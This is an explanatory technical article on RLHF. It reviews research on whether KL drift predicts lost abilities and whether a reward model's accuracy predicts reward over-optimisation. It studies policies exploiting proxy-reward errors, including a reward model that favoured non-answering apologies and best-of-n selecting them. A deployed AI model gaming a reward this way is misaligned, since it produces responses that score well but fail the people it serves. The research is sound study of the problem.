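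Adding an axis for every known bias helps, but each new axis tends to put more methods on the frontier. If 20 methods had independent random scores, an average of 3.6 would be on the frontier with two axes and 7.3 with three, because a method needs only one strong score to avoid being dominated. With enough axes, the frontier rules out almost nothing, and developers have to decide which features matter most. They also need some people to read the responses without a checklist, as OpenAI's expert testers did, since that is how a bias without an axis is likely to be noticed.

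## Whether drift predicts the loss of other abilities

Developers often limit drift to protect abilities that the reward does not measure, such as translation or arithmetic. They assume that the further a policy moves on its training prompts, the more of these other abilities it loses. Researchers who study forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns new ones, have found that this assumption holds better for comparing types of training than for judging a single model.

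### What InstructGPT lost, and what brought it back

When Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model with PPO, its scores fell on several public benchmarks. These are the scores with worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
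| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and many DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers. HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. Mixing pretraining text into the PPO updates recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of the loss on DROP and in translation. The researchers had used SQuADv2 and DROP to test how much pretraining text to add, so translation is the fairer check.

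The same PPO model got better at other tasks. Its accuracy at judging whether a passage supports a conclusion rose from 61% to 71%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of its answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%. A single drift figure covers all these gains and losses, so it can't show which abilities improved or declined.

Some of the loss probably happened before PPO. In translation, the supervised model was already 4.9 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model ended up 13.3 points below. PPO started from a similar model with less supervised training, so the exact split between the two stages may differ. Researchers usually measure drift from the supervised model, which leaves out anything lost during supervised training.

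A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the lost abilities. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 2.0, 100 times the default. Reward on held-out prompts fell sharply, yet scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, even though the penalty in this test pulled the policy towards GPT-3, which still had the abilities.

The likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the training prompts, which here were requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. More than 96% of the dataset was English. If the prompts contain almost no French to translate, a policy can lose its ability to translate French while its measured drift hardly changes. The pretraining term adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(x)]$ to the objective, where $x$ is ordinary text from the original training data. This continues to train the policy to predict many kinds of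 text that customers rarely ask for.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) plots reward against retained ability instead of drift. Lin, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions and then optimised it mainly by rejection sampling. In each round, they sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the model on the highest-reward response to each prompt.

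As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, but common-sense question answering improved before it declined. If drift grew throughout the run, as it usually does, its early growth came with better common-sense answers but worse translation.

The researchers tried several ways to limit these losses: stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the output probabilities, and training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Each preserved some ability but gave up some reward. The simplest method, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF, did better than nearly all the others. WARP uses the same interpolation to trace a curve of reward against KL divergence. For PPO, averaging also gave a better trade-off than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

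Adding pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation, even with four times as many pretraining tokens as RLHF tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that the sample covered too little of the original 1.2 trillion tokens to preserve every ability.

Their explanation for averaging starts from a simplified model in which each network relies on $n$ clues, any of which may fail. If the two networks share $n_o$ clues and their tasks are similar, averaging strengthens the combined signal by a factor of

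$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}.$$

With 20 clues each and 10 in common, the factor is 1.15. It falls to 1 when the networks rely on identical clues, because averaging then adds no information. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't help either, because one task's clues are useless for the other.

This suggests averaging the layers closest to the input, where different tasks probably need similar information about words. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, reward and benchmark scores both improved. They saw the same pattern after DPO and PPO. The theory describes a one-layer classifier, so it explains the result only by analogy.

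A refined version of averaging gives different layers different shares of the RLHF weights. It also raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the difference in win rate is less than one standard error if the results are treated as unpaired. The win rates are good evidence that averaging did not reduce quality much, but weak evidence that it improved quality.

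Lin and colleagues showed that two models with the same reward can retain different amounts of ability, a difference a developer could see only by testing those abilities. They did not plot KL divergence, so their results don't show whether averaging works by reducing drift.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, provide the strongest evidence that drift predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some models by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from other language models. They trained the others by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty.

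The team trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a frontier for each method, plotting performance on older abilities against accuracy on the new task. Six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval, measured the older abilities. Under reinforcement learning, these abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved. Under supervised learning they declined, most steeply after training on mathematics. The team ran the same comparison on a robot-control model, training it to pick up a can and testing it on opening and closing drawers, and reinforcement learning again preserved more. In a further test on chemistry, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all reached high accuracy only by losing older abilities.

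To find out what determined how much ability was lost, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough that they could train a network on it hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. It labelled a digit by naming any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

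They compared the loss with the forward KL divergence on the new task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\right],$$

the opposite direction to the usual drift axis. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. It fitted reinforcement learning and two different supervised labellings alike, even though their frontiers of new skill against old skill were different.

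Other measures of change on the digit task predicted forgetting less well:

| Predictor | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL. Distance between weights was a much worse predictor, although many methods for preventing forgetting work by limiting that distance.

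The team also changed the drift deliberately, to test for more than a correlation. They calculated the labels that would make the network always correct with the least drift, then used supervised training to teach a network those labels. It forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from which of the many correct solutions the network learned, and any algorithm that learned the same solution would have the same advantage.

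In the language models, the curve explained only 71% of the variation in forgetting, so the typical prediction error was about 54% of the spread in forgetting, compared with 20% on the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. Even if they are right, noise of this size would limit what a developer could infer from one measurement.

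### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

When several answers are correct, some correct policies require more drift than others. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers to a prompt and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$ the original model's chance of giving one. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid S)\big).$$

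The first term is the unavoidable drift. The second is zero if the policy keeps the original proportions among correct answers. Suppose that, for an even digit, the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16. Raising them all to 0.2 causes 0.22 nats of drift. Learning to answer 0 for every even digit, as one set of supervised labels required, is just as accurate but causes 1.83 nats of drift.

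Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions closer to the starting model because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on responses it has just written. This favours correct answers that were already common, whereas supervised training pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, on-policy training converges to the correct policy with the least reverse KL from the starting model, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. It also covers only reverse KL, although forward KL was the better predictor of the loss of other abilities.

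GRPO also differs from supervised training in that it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To test whether this or the source of the answers explained the results, the researchers tried an on-policy method that used only correct answers and an offline method that used both kinds. The on-policy method behaved like GRPO and the offline one like supervised training, so the source of the answers explained the results.

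Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind ODIN, independently reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve Countdown arithmetic puzzles. Supervised training on MMLU raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

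Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to this trade-off, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The penalty was therefore not the main reason reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Supervised training on correct answers that the model generated before training began still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it and took much less compute than generating them at every step.

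The team's simulations, which used bell curves to represent an old skill and a new one, suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage in retaining old skills has limits. When the starting policy was a single curve, the objective corresponding to reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old skill than the supervised one. When the starting policy had two curves, that objective kept the old skill almost intact, but it lost more as the new skill moved further from anything the policy already did.

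### Where the prediction breaks down

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forward KL, estimated from 100 examples of each new task, predicted forgetting in their smaller models. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the KL divergence, then the average drop in performance on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Supervised, own earlier answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
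|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL divergence and loss is 0.52. The rank correlation is only 0.54, so a curved relationship does not explain why the correlation is so low.

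GRPO has the lowest KL divergence and the smallest loss of other abilities in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with more KL divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. Drift reliably separated reinforcement learning from supervised learning, but it was no better than chance at ranking the two supervised models. Choosing between two checkpoints from similar runs is closer to comparing the two supervised models.

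A fixed limit on drift would also have failed. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. The two figures are hard to compare because the tasks differed and total KL divergence depends on answer length. A developer could perhaps calibrate a limit for one model and one task, but would first have to measure the lost abilities.

### What changes when the reward is learned

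Neither team's reinforcement learning experiments used a learned reward model. With a right-or-wrong reward, many policies can earn the maximum, and on-policy training tends to find the one closest to the starting model. A learned reward model, however, rarely gives two responses the same score, so without a KL penalty the optimal policy always writes the highest-scoring response.

The difference in drift can be very large. If half of the original model's answers are correct, always answering correctly requires a drift of at least 0.69 nats. But if the response with the highest learned reward is 50 tokens long and the original model gives each token a probability of one third, always writing that response requires a drift of about 55 nats. On-policy training may approach this optimum gradually, but no other optimum is closer to the original model.

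Models can lose old abilities in RLHF even when they are trained with an on-policy reinforcement learning method such as PPO. InstructGPT's PPO model scored 14 points lower on SQuADv2 than its supervised model. The LLaMA-7B model that solved fewer HumanEval problems after fine-tuning was also trained with PPO. These cases differ from the newer experiments in many ways besides the reward, so they don't isolate the reward's effect.

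Even good evidence that low drift preserves old skills would not show that the policy is improving at the task it is rewarded for. The policies in the ODIN experiments, for example, had nearly identical MMLU scores, although some were much wordier than others.

### Loss of variety

A policy can also lose variety while every response remains good. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among $N$ equally good responses, and the fine-tuned policy uses only those responses. Its entropy, a standard measure of variety, is

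$$H(\pi) = \log N - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Each nat of drift removes one nat of variety without improving quality. Small errors in a reward model are enough to cause this drift. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy drifts by about $0.2^2/(2\times 0.1^2) = 2$ nats, which reduces the effective number of responses by a factor of $e^2$, from 1,000 to about 135.

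A win rate would not show the loss of variety. Judges usually compare one response from each model, and because all the responses are equally good, neither model would have an advantage. But someone who asked for ten story ideas would notice the repetition. Variety can also disappear across prompts, as it did in the over-optimised Reddit summaries that described one poster after another as stubborn.

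This change increases KL divergence, but discarding bad answers could produce the same two nats. To tell the difference, a developer has to generate several responses to each prompt, count how many are meaningfully different, and check their quality. Comparing responses to different prompts would also reveal a shared template.

### What to test besides drift

A benchmark set should cover abilities that the training prompts rarely use. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safeguards. They also tested conversation with AlpacaEval, which showed a loss that an arithmetic test alone would have missed. The eight-billion-parameter Llama's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on Countdown puzzles, but was 42.0% after GRPO.

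Evaluators should run each test with and without worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, InstructGPT's supervised model scored 15.8 on DROP, against GPT-3's 27.5. With examples, it scored slightly higher than GPT-3. The supervised model could probably still work out the answers but, without examples, had stopped giving them in the expected form. PPO's loss on DROP remained even with examples, which makes a real loss of ability more likely. Users may care about both problems, but a change in answer format and a loss of ability call for different remedies.

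Results should be given separately for each ability, since an average could hide a fall in translation behind a rise in common sense. The pretrained and supervised models should both be included as baselines, to separate losses from supervised fine-tuning from losses from RLHF. Some tests should not be used to choose settings. Tests much larger than HumanEval are available, such as DROP, which has 9,536 questions in the version used for InstructGPT.

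Developers can also measure KL divergence on prompts from these tests, which would cover some of what the training prompts leave out. This requires no correct answers, so it is an easy way to decide which checkpoints to examine first. But a low value doesn't justify skipping the tests, because the Qwen model with a KL divergence of only 3.0 had lost 14 points on other tasks.

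## Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts over-optimisation

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark for reward models, ranks them this way. Testing accuracy takes minutes, while a curve of gold reward against drift takes a training run and a trusted judge. If accuracy predicted how much true quality a policy gains or loses under optimisation, developers could skip most of the curves. Implicit accuracy failed to predict win rates in DPO-type training, but in that setting the policy acts as its own reward model.

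### Ten reward models that took turns as the judge

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs for all ten, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Any of the ten can supply the gold reward while another serves as the proxy, which gives 90 proxy-gold pairs without any human ratings.

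They define the loss from using a faulty proxy as policy regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies within the same limit on drift. Regret is 0 for the best of these policies and 1 for the worst. Nobody can search them all, so the researchers measured a substitute, the normalised drop ratio:

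$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

The starting policy is $\pi_0$, and the other two policies come from optimising it against the proxy and against the gold reward with identical settings. If optimising the gold reward directly raises it by 2.0, and optimising the proxy raises the gold reward by 1.2, the ratio is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. Despite the ratio's name, a higher value means that less gold reward is lost by optimising the proxy. A negative value means that the policy optimised against the proxy has a lower gold reward than $\pi_0$.

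The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and optimised policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts. Best-of-n used 1,280 samples per prompt, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, and PPO ran without a KL penalty. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was 0.753 for best-of-n and 0.610 for PPO.

These correlations are too weak for choosing between similar reward models. Policies trained on equally accurate proxies often had quite different drop ratios. Wen and colleagues also ranked the policies for each gold model and averaged 1/rank for the policy trained on the most accurate proxy. This average would be 0.5 if that policy always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

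Accuracy alone also cannot determine how much over-optimisation occurs, because it is symmetric. If model A agrees with model B on 80% of pairs, B agrees with A on 80%, so accuracy is the same whichever is the gold model. The drop ratios were not symmetric, so two cases with identical accuracy could have different drop ratios depending on which model was the gold model.

The correlations are uncertain because the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models. When Wen and colleagues reused these models to study the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48 instead of 0.61. It rose to 0.67 at a penalty of 0.05 and fell to 0.63 at 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and so more predictable.

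### What accuracy would predict if errors were random noise

If gold rewards are normally distributed and the proxy adds only independent normal noise, the gold reward rises by a fixed share of every proxy gain (regressional Goodhart). Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how that share depends on accuracy, but the relationship also has a simple formula.

Take two random responses, and let $D$ be the difference in their gold rewards and $\hat D$ the difference in their proxy rewards. With $\sigma_r$ for the spread of gold rewards and $\sigma_z$ for the spread of the noise, the correlation between $D$ and $\hat D$ is

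$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2}}.$$

The proxy ranks the pair correctly when $D$ and $\hat D$ have the same sign. After rescaling, $\hat D$ can be written as $\rho D + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$, where $E$ is independent of $D$ and has the same spread. The point $(D, E)$ is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs disagree in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arccos\rho$, so they disagree with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Accuracy is therefore

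$$a = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

and solving for $\rho$ gives $\rho = \sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$. The share of a proxy gain that is retained as gold reward is $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2) = \rho^2$, so

$$\text{retained share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

| Accuracy | Retained share of the proxy gain | Drop ratio under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
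| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the drop ratio, $\rho$. It is higher than the retained share because it compares the gold gain with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly, not with the proxy's inflated gain. At 75% accuracy, half of the reported gain is real, but the policy still gets 71% of the available improvement.

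The accuracy in this formula is agreement with the gold reward on random pairs of the policy's responses, whereas published accuracies usually measure agreement with human choices. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of labellers' choices, which would imply a retained share of 0.41. But labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each picked the better response about 84% of the time. The reward model would then have been right on about 82% of pairs, which would imply a retained share of 0.73. This correction is crude, since labellers' mistakes probably cluster on pairs of similar quality and a reward model can learn the mistakes they share.

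A benchmark can overstate a reward model's accuracy if it pairs good answers with obviously bad ones. A score of 90% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that 90% of a policy's reward gain will be real.

### Where the noise model fails

When Wen and colleagues plotted their pairs under best-of-n, some departed from the predicted curve, most clearly as optimisation went on. Gold reward hardly fell with increasing drift when the judge was the model trained on unflipped labels. With a judge trained on 15% flipped labels, it fell noticeably under nearly every proxy, which cannot happen under the noise model. The results differed even though some pairs in the two cases had similar accuracy.

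A rare but systematic error can make the selected responses much worse while barely lowering the reward model's accuracy. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are apologies that don't answer the question, and the reward model scores every apology above every real answer but ranks every other pair correctly. It misranks only the 3.9% of random pairs that contain exactly one apology, so its accuracy is 96%, and the formula predicts a retained share of 0.98. Yet best-of-10 would return an apology for 18% of prompts, and best-of-100 for 87%.

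*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are, but flipping labels at random would not reproduce this one, because random flips are unrelated to what a response says. They blur the boundary between good and bad responses without giving the reward model a consistent wrong preference. The 90 pairs may therefore make accuracy look more informative than it is for ordinary reward models.

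Wen and colleagues tested two other sources of error under best-of-n. They varied the base model, using versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and separately varied the amount of training data from a tenth of the set to all of it. The correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio was much lower when they varied the amount of data than when they varied the base model. They suggest this is because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were too similar. This limit matters in practice because developers often have to choose between similar reward models.

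### Changing the test pairs or the statistic

Some of the weakness may lie in how accuracy is measured. Wen and colleagues sampled new responses to the RewardBench prompts and compared several statistics by their Spearman correlation with the drop ratio:

| Statistic | Responses per prompt | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| $\xi$ rank correlation | 5 | 0.677 | 0.688 |
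| Expected calibration error | 5 | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Five responses per prompt give ten pairs instead of one. Correlation rose only slightly, but the results varied much less from one sample of responses to another. For accuracy under best-of-n, the standard deviation fell from 0.039 to 0.015. The $\xi$ coefficient, which did best, sorts the responses by gold reward and measures how much the proxy's ranking jumps between neighbours.

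Extra responses also require more labelling. For a fixed number of human comparisons, more responses per prompt still helped with best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when the number of comparisons was small. They gave no significant advantage with PPO.

Calibration error was almost useless for predicting over-optimisation. It measures whether score gaps match the preference probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to them. Doubling every score would change the calibration error but not which of 1,280 responses has the highest score, so best-of-n would choose the same response. Good calibration may be useful for other purposes, but it is little help in predicting which responses optimisation will favour.

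For best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy best predicted over-optimisation when measured on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. Pairs of a very good response and a middling one worked best for PPO, probably because PPO had moved the policy further towards high-scoring responses. Sampling the test responses from the policy's starting model gave no consistent advantage.

The prompts used to measure accuracy should resemble those the policy will receive. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the drop ratio on mathematics, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. A reward model with high average accuracy can still be weak in the one subject a developer cares about.

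### A perfectly accurate reward model that teaches slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that when the scores vary little among responses the policy is likely to write (low reward variance), both proxy and gold reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

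A simple policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response shows why. The effect of that number on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

The squares of these effects add up to at most the variance of the reward, so the gradient is never longer than the reward's standard deviation. If a reward model scores three likely responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, it may have ranked them perfectly, but the gradient barely moves the policy towards the best one.

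A small gradient at the start might still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small. For language models that generate text token by token, the time needed for a given gain in reward is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Comparing the variances of different reward models makes sense only if the models share a scale, since multiplying every reward by ten raises the variance a hundredfold.

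A further theorem shows that, for the simple kind of policy above, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model under which progress is arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it is much faster. The inaccurate model only needs to give one good response a far higher reward than all the others. Its mistakes on other responses matter little if the policy moves quickly to that one. The theorem shows that accurate reward models can lead to slow progress, not that they tend to.

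In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. They used ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on data with different shares of pairs written by the starting policy, and made a sixth by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
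|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one imperfect proxy worked better than training on the gold reward directly. Across the six proxies, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

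The negative correlation comes largely from the artificial sixth model. The five ordinary proxies rank in the same order by variance and by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't show which of the two matters. Accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, because the proxy that scored highest on that measure was the worst of the five at ranking the policy's own responses.

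Reward variance predicts how fast a policy learns, which is different from how far it can safely be optimised. Over longer training against a proxy, gold reward levelled off sooner than it did in training against the gold reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. A high-variance reward model can therefore look better when gold reward is plotted against epochs, while an accurate one looks better when it is plotted against KL divergence. In a test of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and gold reward did not rise correspondingly.

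Best-of-n is an exception because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which helps explain why accuracy tends to predict best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### Measuring the gap between the curves

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce the whole curve to one number and look for benchmarks that predict it. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. They then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold reward, giving a curve $f$, and to the proxy reward, giving a curve $g$. With $x$ for the square root of KL divergence and $k$ for the end of the range, their degree of over-optimisation is

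$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

A value of 0 means the proxy tracks the gold reward exactly. The gold reward was a strong reward model's score in one version and the answer's correctness in the other.

The name is slightly misleading, because $\gamma$ can be large even if the gold reward never falls. If a fixed share $s$ of every proxy gain is also a gain in gold reward, then $\gamma = (1-s)/s$. At 75% accuracy, the noise model gives $s = 0.5$ and so $\gamma = 1$, although more optimisation would still improve the policy. A gold-reward curve that rises and then collapses could also have $\gamma = 1$.

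Across 14 open reward models, $\gamma$ was strongly related to the results of the optimised policies. When $\gamma$ uses correct answers, part of this relationship is automatic, because best-of-64 accuracy on the same 500 problems is a point on the curve $f$. PPO is a more independent test, and $\gamma$ still explained more than 70% of the variation in its results.

Computing $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tested how well 16 benchmark designs that need less computation track it. The table shows the share of variation in $\gamma$ that seven of these designs each explained for a policy specialised in mathematics. "Rewritten" means GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one.

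| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.032 |
| Human | A random model | One pair | 0.252 |
| Rewritten | GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.179 |
| Rewritten | A random model | One pair | 0.820 |
| Rewritten | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Must beat all three | 0.214 |
| Rewritten | Three random models | Must beat all three | 0.915 |
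| Three random models | Three random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.892 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and accuracy on it predicted almost nothing about over-optimisation. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, while the unaligned GPT-4 wrote long answers, so a reward model could often tell correct from incorrect by length alone. Making correct and incorrect solutions look alike removed this shortcut. Using several wrong answers helped only if they came from different models, because restyling a single answer leaves the same mistake in all three versions.

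Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark just to match $\gamma$. One design with an $R^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. They note that $\gamma$ depends on the optimisation method, so a benchmark tuned to it may suit best-of-n better than PPO. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak because, with 14 reward models, a gap this large would appear more than half the time between two independent correlations of equal true strength. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests, since both designs use the same reward models.

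*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that average rewards also miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence optimisation most. It instead compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Two reward models can have identical score distributions and still rank responses differently, so this comparison would complement accuracy but could not replace it.

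### Benchmark scores and PPO results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two responses. A separate set of questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, tests whether the model treats equally good answers alike.

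The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and differences in style, reports a similar relationship for coding and mathematics.

PPO results were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the same Tulu model against each of 17 of the reward models and averaged each resulting model's scores on nine tests. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before this fine-tuning.

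| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, similar training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family, different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

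Among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference after PPO. The Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-n, but PPO against them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models and the policy coming from different model families. The best-of-16 results show that these reward models could rank the starting policy's responses well, so PPO may have achieved little because of low reward variance, as in the work by Razin and colleagues, or because the reward models misjudged responses that the policy wrote later in training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

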